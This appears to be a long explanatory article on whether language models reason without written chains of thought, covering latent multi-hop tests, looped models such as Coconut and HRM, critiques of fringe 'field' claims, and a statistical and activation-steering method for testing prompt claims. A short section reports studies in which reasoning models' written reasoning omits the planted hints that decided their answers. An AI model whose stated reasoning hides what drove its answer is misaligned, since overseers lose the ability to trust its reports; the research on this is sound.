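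English was always the wrong answer in this test, so a model that ignored the problem and always switched languages would score 100%. To check for this, the researchers ran 800 items on which English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5%. That rules out constant switching as a general explanation for the scores, but models tend to reply in the language of the prompt, which would have helped them on the 800 items.

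The two scores are more informative together. A model that switches in a share $p$ of cases, whatever the problem, scores $p$ on the main test and $1-p$ on the reversed one, for a total of 100%, so only a total well above 100% is evidence of reasoning. If both models matched the average on the reversed test, GPT-4.5's total would be about 161%, which is strong evidence, and Llama 4 Scout's would be about 98%, which is no evidence.

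In a further test with increasingly large sums, GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% and the much smaller GPT-4o mini 85.8%. The prompt always gave a wrong total, about 20% too high or too low, and told the model to switch languages if the total was wrong. A model could therefore pass by roughly estimating the sum or by switching out of habit. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that some models used such shortcuts and say they can't reliably detect this.

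Questions that combine two facts allow a stricter test if the model can't skip the middle step. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer correctly without identifying the year, 1984, if it had often seen her name near "United States". In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

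*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses invented facts, which no model can have seen in combination. The models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the facts through fine-tuning. They couldn't silently combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The success with mixed pairs is good evidence of silent reasoning, while the failure may reflect how fine-tuning stores facts more than a general inability to combine them.

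Even when the prompt supplies the facts, so the model doesn't have to recall them, answering a question about them can be too hard for a fairly large model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with questions that require following a link from one person to another and then finding the second person's birth year. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. Without any background text, every configuration except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 points of guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% after training on a trillion tokens, but 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Results were similar with other wordings and answer formats.

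Leading commercial models do better. In separate tests, a researcher used facts these models had already learned, with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The model had to answer immediately, and always guessing the most common answer would have been right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
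|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

None of the models did much better than chance with four steps. Ignorance of the facts doesn't explain this. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on the silent test, knew 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning. When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 silently solved every two-step and three-step question. So the bottleneck seems to be recalling one fact after another from the weights. (The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off its reasoning. The researcher discarded replies that came with reasoning but put the chance of a serious overestimate at a bit under 10%.)

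Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their scores with the help of filler, a count from 1 to 300 that the prompt added after each question. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on questions with two steps and from 18% to 34% on those with three. In the researcher's earlier mathematics tests, filler and repeating the problem had each improved recent models' performance without written reasoning. These gains are recent. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, but cautions that larger models might. Since a fixed count can't record intermediate results, the models must be using the extra positions for more parallel work, perhaps to make each recall more reliable.

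GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. Another tester gave it a puzzle about an airport named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The easiest version named the city the airport serves. In the others, shown in the table, the model first had to work out the city. The answer is the same each time. The API, OpenAI's interface for programmers, reported no hidden reasoning.

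| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the river described as the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

We would expect this decline if Astra had to work through the extra links. If it had only associated the subject of the question with the final answer, they shouldn't have mattered much. However, the longer questions are also more confusing to read, and the percentages come from 20 or 50 repetitions of a single question, so they are weak evidence about other questions of the same length.

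A time horizon summarises a model's performance on many tasks as the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Without written reasoning, earlier models had time horizons of about two or three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The same testers had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

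Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, so the estimate is rough. Excluding every task set in which all the questions gave the same result lowers the estimate to about 9 minutes. Minutes of human work also don't translate directly into steps. Astra failed some chains of facts that a person who knew the facts could probably follow in under two minutes.

### Text that leaves out the reason

A model's written reasoning may omit what determined its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The models in Wu and colleagues' tests also rarely mentioned the answers in their prompts. The percentages apply to planted hints, and written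 reasoning about ordinary problems may be more or less complete.

The text can also contain steps that make little difference to the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open models in which between 30% and 60% of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions. The article also reports that the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text and found that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati suspects that the text works less like a logic chain than like someone mumbling to jog their memory, filling the context with words that make the right answer easier to retrieve.

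This is probably the closest a prominent researcher has come to claiming that models reason without logic chains. But Kambhampati doesn't claim that they reason without templates, since he thinks they retrieve something approximate from their training. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and says the company's model reasons "like a human would". Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI doesn't publish the raw text of its models' reasoning.

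Both sides may be right about different problems. When a model can find the answer without writing out its reasoning, the written steps can be incomplete or wrong without affecting the answer. When a problem needs more sequential steps than the model's layers provide, as tracking the cups eventually does, at least some of the text has to carry intermediate results. But those results might be in a form no reader would recognise. William Merrill, whose theorems show what written tokens can add, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense".

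### Models that loop instead of writing

Some developers have tried to give models extra sequential steps without the written text. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is a modified version of GPT-2 that Shibo Hao and colleagues built at Meta in 2024. An ordinary model turns its final activation vector into a token and turns that token back into a vector. Coconut skips both conversions and feeds the vector back in as the next input. Each pass through the loop adds as much depth as a written token would, and the vector can carry much more information than a single word.

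Hao and colleagues compared it with a GPT-2 model they had trained to write out its reasoning. The table gives the results as reported in Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*.

| Task | Coconut | GPT-2 with written reasoning | Tokens Coconut used, compared with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 98.8% | 98.8% | About a tenth |
| Reasoning with many options | 97% | 77.5% | About a third |
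| Elementary mathematics | 34% | 43% | About a third |

The gain on the task with many options makes sense if a vector can keep several possibilities open, whereas a written step usually commits the model to one. Hao describes the advantage similarly. The loss on mathematics is substantial, at 34% against 43%. Hao suspects that it comes from adapting a model that had already learned to work with text, but this explanation has not been tested. All these results come from a model with 124 million parameters.

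Coconut is good evidence that a model can reason through continuous states without writing words. It is much weaker evidence that a model can reason without logic chains, because the developers trained it on written chains, gradually replaced the written steps with vectors, and fixed the number of loops in advance.

A recurrent-depth model can vary how many times it runs some of its layers. Geiping, Goldstein and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. Two layers process the input, a block of four can run repeatedly, and two more produce the next token. With 25 passes through the block, the input goes through 2 + 25 × 4 + 2 = 104 layers. The model stops repeating the block when another pass no longer changes its state much. According to Quanta Magazine, it scored about 28% on elementary mathematics, while an Allen Institute for AI model with twice as many parameters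 scored about 4%.

This model runs the same block repeatedly, so it can settle into an attractor in a sense that an ordinary transformer can't. The paper reports that the state converged to a fixed point at many tokens but circled in an orbit at some important ones, such as a number in a mathematics problem. Someone who claims that a model reasons by settling could test the idea here, treating each pass through the block as a time step. The procedure that does the settling is still stored, however, in the block's weights, which come from training.

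The technique may already be in commercial use. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra is a looped transformer of roughly this kind. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI responded that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning.

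The improvement in silent recall is surprising if the depth has changed so little. Loops may help by letting a model retrieve a fact on a second pass through its layers. Suppose a fact is stored in layer 5 of a 32-layer model, but the model only computes which fact is needed in layer 20. An ordinary model has already passed layer 5 by then, but a model that runs its layers twice reaches it again at step 37. This would fit the evidence that successive recall is the bottleneck. However, OpenAI attributes the gain to a more capable model and not to loops, and nobody outside the company can test which explanation is right.

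### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is the best example of a bold claim about reasoning without written steps that others have been able to test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), mostly at the company Sapient Intelligence, presented it as a small network inspired by the brain. It has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed computation. If $x$ is the puzzle, $z_L$ the fast state and $z_H$ the slow one, the network repeats

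$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \ \text{ several times, then } \quad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L) \ \text{ once}$$

The functions $f_L$ and $f_H$ are small transformers. After a number of these cycles, the network produces a complete answer. An outer loop then feeds the states back in for another round, so the network can refine the answer.

The developers reported that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule and must apply that rule to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5% in their comparison. HRM had only 27 million parameters, was trained on about 1,000 examples, and wrote no chain of thought. It also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while the language models in the comparison solved none. The developers attributed much of this performance to the interaction between the two modules.

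In August 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation tested the published model on puzzles its developers had not seen. The model scored 32%, lower than the original figure but still impressive for such a small network. The foundation then changed one part at a time to find out where the performance came from.

The hierarchy mattered little. When an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the two modules, it scored within about 5 points of HRM without any special tuning. The outer loop mattered much more, particularly during training. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points compared with none.

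The training material mattered too. To solve a puzzle, HRM received the puzzle's identification number instead of its example pairs. It had learned what the number meant by training on those examples and on many variants in which the grids were rotated, reflected or recoloured. About 300 variants of each puzzle worked nearly as well as the 1,000 the developers used. When the foundation trained the network only on examples from the puzzles in the test, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% after the full training.

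So HRM could adapt to a new puzzle only by first training on its examples, which changed its weights. This kind of adaptation is useful, but it is almost the opposite of keeping the weights fixed and letting the model's state change to suit the input. Most of the information about a puzzle's rule was stored in the network's weights before it began to answer.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design by replacing the two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model. She interprets the slow state as the current answer and the fast state as working memory, which makes an appeal to the brain unnecessary. With 7 million parameters, the model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. A version without attention, with about 5 million parameters, solved 87% of the hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with about 75% for the version with attention. These results support the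 foundation's finding that repeated refinement accounts for most of the performance. They also strengthen one part of the original claim, because a very small network can solve hard puzzles by repeatedly updating a continuous state.

Ren and Liu (2026) examined how HRM's state changes in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* On many Sudoku puzzles, HRM's answer stayed wrong for a while and then suddenly became right, rather than improving steadily from one round to the next. Some puzzles had several fixed points (states that further updates leave unchanged), and the network could get stuck in a wrong one. It could also fail on a puzzle with only one empty cell, because it hadn't learned to stay at a solution after finding it.

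They concluded that the network seems to guess a fixed point instead of reasoning its way to one. If so, giving it more guesses should help. Its score rose from 54.5% to 96.9% when they added easier puzzles to its training and combined answers from altered versions of a puzzle and from several saved versions of the network.

HRM comes closest of the systems here to what the strong field claim describes, since it settles into attractors and writes no steps. But the tests also show that it can settle on a wrong answer, and that its attractors depend on weights learned from thousands of variants of the same puzzles.

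### Elohim and the Resonance Intelligence Core

Two self-published proposals would give up transformers altogether. Elohim, which its author describes in the LessWrong post *ELOHIM*, is a network of 4,000 simulated neurons in a three-dimensional space. The author wants curiosity, memory and creativity to emerge from five simple laws instead of from engineering. The first law is

$$\tau_i \frac{du_i}{dt} = -u_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + I_i$$

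Here $u_i$ is the state of neuron $i$, $\tau_i$ determines how slowly it reacts, $W_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection from neuron $j$, $x_j$ is that neuron's output, and $I_i$ is the input. Under the other laws, the network feeds its output from ten time steps earlier back into itself and subtracts most of that output from new input, leaving mainly the unexpected part. These laws also keep each neuron's total connection strength constant and make the network learn faster when its state is stable. Unlike the weights of a deployed language model, Elohim's connections keep changing while it runs.

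This is a field in a much more literal sense than a transformer's activations, and the post gives equations, parameters and a link to the code. It reports a 51-fold range of learning rates and a 4.1-fold difference in speed between slow and fast neurons. Both results follow from the chosen settings. For example, the learning rate is proportional to $1 + 50c^4$, where $c$ measures stability from 0 to 1, so its maximum is 51 times its minimum. Neither result shows that the network learns anything useful.

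The author entered Elohim in a competition based on ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games, but describes the results as ongoing and expressly doesn't claim a competitive score. A test of the central idea would need that score and the score of an agent that moves at random. Running the same network with learning switched off would show whether its changing connections help, and removing one law at a time would show whether all five are necessary. The network's prediction also needs checking, because it is a scaled copy of earlier output, which will match the next input only in some environments.

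Even if Elohim did well, it would not be reasoning without anything stored. Before the games, the author exposes it to four artificial environments, including one with a bouncing point, and the fifth law is supposed to engrave stable patterns deeply in its connections. The author acknowledges that Elohim can't yet extract an explicit rule such as "rotate 90° clockwise" and apply it to every case, and calls this the central open problem.

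Bostick (2025), in *Resonance Intelligence Core*, makes larger claims. He describes a system that needs no training, doesn't predict tokens and can't hallucinate, because it produces an answer only when waves in a "resonance field" align. It turns an input into waves with frequencies derived from prime numbers and adds them up:

$$C(x,t) = \sum_k \frac{1}{p_k}\, e^{\,i(f_k t + \chi_k x)}, \qquad f_k = 2\pi \log p_k$$

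In this formula, $p_k$ is the $k$-th prime, $x$ is a position, $t$ is time, and $\chi_k$ is a shift that also depends on the prime. The system divides the energy in the peaks of the field by the energy in the noise. If the ratio is above 1, it converts the peaks into an output. Otherwise, it adjusts the waves and tries again.

Anyone can calculate this sum, but it isn't yet a method for answering questions. The formula has no separate term for the input, so the input can only enter through the position or the choice of primes. To test the system, we would need the exact rule that turns a sentence into those values, the number of primes, and definitions of "peak" and "noise". The number of primes matters because at $x = 0$ and $t = 0$, every wave equals 1 and the sum is $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + \dots$, which grows without limit as we add primes.

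Bostick compares the system with language models in a table of attributes, such as energy use and failure modes, but gives no measurements. Testing the claim that the system can't hallucinate would require questions with known answers, because waves that align well could represent a false sentence as easily as a true one. The test would also have to count how often the system answers, since a system that never answers makes no mistakes.

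The proposed design also uses templates, in the ordinary sense of stored patterns, even though it compares them as waves. It stores earlier fields that passed the alignment test, corrects new ones by comparing them with a stored target, and maps the peaks to a predefined vocabulary. People who make the field claim usually deny that the system does these things.

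## How to test a particular claim

Claims about existing language models are easier to check than Bostick's claims about his Resonance Intelligence Core, because many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with a good graphics card can run a small open-weight model, compare its responses to different prompts, and read or change its activations. Readers can also search the training text of the OLMo models.

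### Turning the claim into predictions

Suppose a user says that a prompt makes a model "stop using templates and reason as a field". It isn't clear what result would show this to be false. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt, 2020) argued that research on neural networks relied too heavily on intuition, and encouraged researchers to turn their intuitions into clear hypotheses that evidence could refute. For this claim, that means naming the model, the problems, the prompts to compare and the result that the claim rules out. One version might be "This model solves more new word problems with the field prompt than with any other prompt of the same length." Another might be "With the field prompt, this model's answers don't depend on intermediate results."

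Measurements also need plain names. *LLM "curving" via prompting* labels its plots with terms such as "Chaos Force" and "Ontological Grip". A respondent read the formulas and translated the first as the variation in activations from layer to layer, and the second as a scaled average length of the vectors in deep layers. "Topological Curvature" turned out to measure the model's uncertainty about the next token. The poster can keep the original names for intuition, but plain names let a sceptic reproduce the plots without accepting the theory.

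The next step is to write down what each rival explanation predicts. Field claims vary, so the table uses one reasonable version, in which the prompt puts the model into a single undivided state that produces the better answers. The first row covers altered problems with either new numbers or new conditions.

| Test | Text lookup | Pattern with slots | Learned procedure | Distinct field state | Same prediction |
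|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered problems | Wrong on both kinds | Right with new numbers, wrong with new conditions | Right on both kinds | Right on both kinds | Procedure and field |
| Training-data search | Finds the problem with its answer | Finds problems of the same form, but not this answer | Finds the method in many forms, but not this answer | Doesn't find this answer | Procedure and field, and often pattern too |
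| Patching an intermediate result | No matching change in the answer | Answer follows the patched result | Answer follows the patched result | No matching change in the answer | Pattern and procedure; lookup and field |
| Transfer of activations to a neutral prompt | No gain on new problems | Gain on problems that fit the pattern | Gain on new problems | Gain on new problems | Procedure and field |

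Of the four tests, only patching separates a field from a learned procedure.

A successful transfer of activations can't separate them. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows why. The researchers gave models example pairs for a task, such as words with their opposites, and added up the average outputs of the few attention heads that mattered most across such tasks. When they inserted the resulting "function vector" into a prompt that contained only a new word, the model carried out the task. Over six tasks, the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, rose from 5.5% to 57.5% on questions it could answer when given ten examples.

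Written instructions produce such vectors too. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), vectors extracted from instructions raised accuracy on bare prompts from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. A vector from a field prompt might therefore help because the prompt acted as an instruction and triggered a procedure the model already had.

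A negative result from patching is informative only if the patch is known to work. The tester should first swap an intermediate result under a plain prompt, as researchers did when they replaced Texas with California, and confirm that the answer changes to match. If the same swap doesn't change the answer to match under the field prompt, and the model still solves the problems, a chain of intermediate results becomes a less likely explanation, though the field prompt might have moved the intermediate result to another layer.

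Someone who believes in attractors can add a prediction that most procedures don't make, namely that a small disturbance will die out. To test it, we can add a small random vector at layer $\ell$, run the rest of the network, and compare the relative size of the disturbance at a later layer $m$ with its relative size at the start:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \tilde h_m - h_m\rVert / \lVert h_m\rVert}{\lVert \tilde h_\ell - h_\ell\rVert / \lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

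Here $h$ is the undisturbed state and $\tilde h$ the disturbed one. A $\rho$ below 1 means the disturbance shrank. However, residual-stream vectors usually grow longer with depth, which lowers $\rho$ for any prompt. The prediction should therefore be that $\rho$ is lower with the field prompt than with comparable prompts.

### Five levels of evidence

The respondent in *LLM "curving" via prompting* also ranked the kinds of evidence someone might offer. The table gives five of the levels and what each one entitles a person to say. ("Hidden states" are activations under another name.)

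| Level | What the tester observes | What the tester may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Output style | Replies sound different | The prompt changes the model's wording |
| Stable behaviour | The change recurs across runs and tasks, and control prompts don't produce it | The prompt puts the model into a distinctive mode of behaviour |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities of possible next tokens differ from those under control prompts | The prompt changes the model's predictions |
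| Hidden states | Activations at stated layers and positions differ from those under control prompts | The prompt changes the model's internal representations |
| Causal effect | Moving or removing the difference in activations moves or removes the behaviour | The difference helps to cause the behaviour |

The original list has a sixth level, just below causal effect, for signs of self-organisation such as recovery from disturbance. The respondent knew of no accepted measure for it and suggested asking how far up the list an effect survives.

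The third and fourth levels are less impressive than they sound. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on a proof that two different prompts almost never give a transformer exactly the same activations. The activations from the field prompt therefore have to differ from those of the control prompts by more than the controls differ from each other, on a measure chosen beforehand.

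A large difference between two sets of activations isn't evidence that adding the difference will have a large effect on the model's behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares 50 behaviours and reports no meaningful relationship between the distance separating the two sets and how well adding their difference changed the behaviour.

### An invented experiment with four prompts

The prompts and results in this example are invented. To test whether a field prompt helps a model solve word problems, we write 200 new problems with numerical answers and give each one to the model with each of four prompts.

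| Prompt | Wording before the problem | What it controls for | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Give the answer. | | 124 (62%) |
| Same-length abstract | Take the whole problem in as a matter of importance, and answer from its overall meaning. | Length and abstract tone | 138 (69%) |
| Physics vocabulary | Fields, tension and equilibrium are ideas in physics. Read the problem below and give the answer. | Words from physics | 136 (68%) |
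| Field | Let the whole problem settle as a field of tension, and answer from its resting state. | | 140 (70%) |

All four prompts also tell the model to write only the final number. Otherwise, the field prompt might help just by making the model write more reasoning. The problems should be moderately hard, since a model that solves 97% of them has almost no room to improve.

The field prompt beats the plain one by 8 points. If we knew only the totals, we would use the formula for two separate sets of scores in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*:

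$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.62 \times 0.38}{200}} \approx 0.047$$

The standard error of the difference is 4.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −1 to 17 points. The result is inconclusive because this interval includes zero.

We can also calculate how many problems would have been enough. Tests usually aim for a 5% significance level, which means that they find a difference in one case out of 20 when none exists, and for 80% power, which means that they detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. These two requirements contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

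$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.4456}{0.08^2} \approx 550$$

We would need about 550 problems for each prompt, or roughly four times as many if the true advantage were only 4 points.

This calculation treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but every prompt received the same problems. We can therefore compare the prompts problem by problem, which removes much of the noise from some problems being harder than others. Let $b$ be the share of problems that only the field prompt solves and $c$ the share that only the plain prompt solves. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's paired formula is then approximately

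$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose only the field prompt solves 24 of the 200 problems and only the plain prompt solves 8. The standard error falls to 2.8 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 13, so the result is no longer inconclusive. If the counts were 50 and 34, the totals would be the same, but the standard error would be 4.5 points and the interval would include zero again. Anyone who publishes such a comparison should therefore include the answers to each problem, not just the two percentages.

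Even a convincing win over the plain prompt would be little evidence for the claim about fields. The same-length abstract prompt scored 69%, so the field wording accounts for at most one point of the eight-point gain. The physics prompt did nearly as well. The gain seems to come from something the three longer prompts share, perhaps just a longer introduction. If the abstract prompt had scored 62% and the physics prompt 70%, we would suspect the vocabulary. The field instruction itself would be the natural explanation only if both had scored near 62%. To support the claim, the field prompt has to clearly beat each of the other prompts.

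"Almost nothing" describes our best estimate, but 200 problems can't rule out an advantage of several points. To show that any advantage is negligible, we would have to choose a margin in advance, say 3 points, and collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fit inside it. If the observed difference is one point and the prompts disagree on 16% of the problems, this takes about 1,500 problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds in advance. It also runs a null test on two samples of the same model, which have no true difference. In our experiment, this would mean running the plain prompt twice and checking that the analysis finds no difference.

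Random sampling of answers adds noise too. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that in paired comparisons this noise typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the sampling noise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, since this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the uncertainty.

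However, ten answers to one question, or to ten paraphrases of it, don't count as answers to ten separate questions. The analysis has to treat each such group as a unit, or the error bars will be too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for these calculations. In its test case, a public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after correction.

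Several versions of each prompt are worth including too, since a single field prompt might win through one lucky phrase.

### Moving the difference to a neutral prompt

If the field prompt beats all three controls, researchers can then test whether an internal state is responsible. They measure how the field prompt changes the model's activations, add that difference to the activations while the model processes a prompt with no field language, and check whether the same improvement appears.

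1. Divide the problems into two halves. Use the first to build the vectors and choose the settings, and keep the second for the final test.
2. Run the model on the first half with all four prompts. Save the residual stream at the last token before the reply, where the model has processed the whole input, at layers about a quarter, a third, half and three-quarters of the way through.
3. At each layer, subtract the plain prompt's activations from the field prompt's and average over the $n$ problems:

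$$v_{\text{field}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h_\ell(\text{field}, x_i) - h_\ell(\text{plain}, x_i)\big]$$

4. Build $v_{\text{abstract}}$ and $v_{\text{physics}}$ in the same way.
5. Draw random vectors and scale them to the length of $v_{\text{field}}$.
6. Choose one layer and one strength $\alpha$ on the first half. Then give the model the second half in a neutral form, such as "Problem: … Answer:", and replace the state at the same token position with $h_\ell + \alpha v$, once for each vector.
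7. Add a vector of zeros as well. If this changes any answer, the code has a fault.

The choice of layer matters. Todd and colleagues got strong effects about a third of the way through their models and much weaker ones in late layers. They took this as a sign that the vector triggers further computation rather than simply pushing the model towards certain words.

The random vectors show the effect of an equally large change in an arbitrary direction. A better control is a vector from a similar but wrong source. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, illustrates this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. Shan took the difference in activations between asking for the number before 3 and asking for the number after it, and added it to a question about which letter comes after "i". If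 the difference carries the change from "after" to "before", the model's answer should shift from "j" towards "h".

On a scale where 1 is a complete shift, the correct difference scored 0.55 over all the numbers and letters. The 32 random vectors averaged about 0.03, but a difference taken from the wrong pair of operations scored about 0.29. Someone who compared the correct difference only with random vectors would have attributed the whole effect to the specific operation, even though the wrong pair produced about half of it. In our experiment, $v_{\text{abstract}}$ and $v_{\text{physics}}$ serve as the wrong operations, so $v_{\text{field}}$ has to outperform them as well as random vectors.

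Multiple-choice problems add the risk that a steering vector may favour an answer's letter rather than its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". When they gave the letters new meanings, the vector for "expected" still tended to favour C. With another dataset, the vectors mostly favoured the meaning, so the outcome is hard to predict. Questions with free numerical answers avoid the problem if the correct answers vary widely.

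The untrained network is a baseline for the fourth level of evidence, where we compare activations without changing them. If a classifier can distinguish field runs from physics runs about as well from the untrained network's activations as from the trained network's, it is probably just detecting the different words in the prompts. The untrained network can't serve as a baseline for accuracy, since a network with random weights solves no problems.

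*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed comparing trained networks with random ones to test explanations of image classifiers. The same comparison has since exposed problems in research on language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain scan in which a dead fish seemed to respond to photographs of people. In the paper's demonstration, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic methods for finding and labelling features, which in many settings scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones.

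A failed transfer doesn't refute the claim. When Todd and colleagues added plain averages of the activations, much as in the steps above, GPT-J reached only 9.5% on bare prompts, compared with 57.5% with function vectors from selected heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that even function vectors didn't work on bare prompts in Gemma 3 models, although these models can follow examples. An ordinary instruction such as "answer in French" is a useful comparison, because if its vector doesn't transfer either, the method is at fault.

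A successful transfer also doesn't show that the field prompt itself works this way. Mishra and colleagues proved that adding a vector almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt produces. The proof concerns only exact matches, which are improbable for any point in a continuous space, and a state very close to a reachable one might behave identically. But their searches on three models didn't find prompts that came close. It is best to test the field prompt directly as well, by subtracting $v_{\text{field}}$ while the model runs with that prompt. If the vector matters there, subtracting it should remove the extra correct answers, and subtracting a random vector of the same length should remove far fewer.

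Other people can repeat these tests only if the tester records the exact model version, the settings, the layers and token positions used, and the full text the model received. Chat software adds markers and sometimes instructions around what a user types, so two people who type the same prompt may be giving the model different text.

### Writing the predictions down first

The procedure leaves many choices open, including the layer, the strength, the scoring rule and whether to pair the results. Someone who tries enough combinations will find one that favours the field prompt. With 36 independent tests at the 5% level, we would expect about two positive results even if no effect existed. Preregistration prevents this because the tester publishes the predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data.

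One LessWrong user tested the rule that a probe can find a fact in a transformer's residual stream only if predicting the next token requires that fact. He trained small transformers on seven kinds of data, including board-game moves and music by Bach. For the last two kinds, he put numerical predictions in a public code repository before he trained the models.

The first concerned paths through mazes. To choose the next step, a model needs its current position and the goal but not the cell where it started. The user therefore predicted that a probe would identify the starting cell at most 10 percentage points more often in a trained model than in an untrained one. The probe succeeded 20% of the time with the trained model and 5% with the untrained one, so the prediction failed.

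He then weakened the rule to allow for attention copying parts of the input forward whether or not they are useful, and tested the new version on records of website visits. He predicted that a probe could find the size category of a visitor's first request, which is part of the input, but not a running count of large responses, which the model would have to compute. The probe found the size category as predicted, but it also found the running count. The second prediction failed by a wide margin, even after he adjusted for how far into the visit each count came.

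Without the public record, he could easily have dismissed a 15-point gap in the maze as a small exception, or claimed he had meant the weaker rule all along. The record made both failures clear. He gives what remains of his hypothesis about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test. His failed predictions are more informative than most successful transcripts, although the models were small and he chose the adjustment in the second test after seeing the data.

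Shan also fixed her rules in advance. Of her 36 candidate transfers, five passed in the first set of data and three in the second, but only one passed in both. But she kept her records private, so outsiders can't check the order of events. A public registry with its own timestamps is safer than private records or a code repository, where authors can alter the dates.

For the four-prompt experiment, the document should contain the exact prompts, the number of problems, the paired analysis, the rule for choosing a layer, and the smallest advantage that would matter. It should also state a result that would count against the claim, such as "the field prompt beats the same-length prompt by less than 3 points".

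### What closed models allow

People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't read or change the models' activations. The respondent in the curving thread calls such systems "mostly output-level from the outside". Users can still run the whole four-prompt experiment and reach the second level of evidence. Some companies' APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which gives partial access to the third level.

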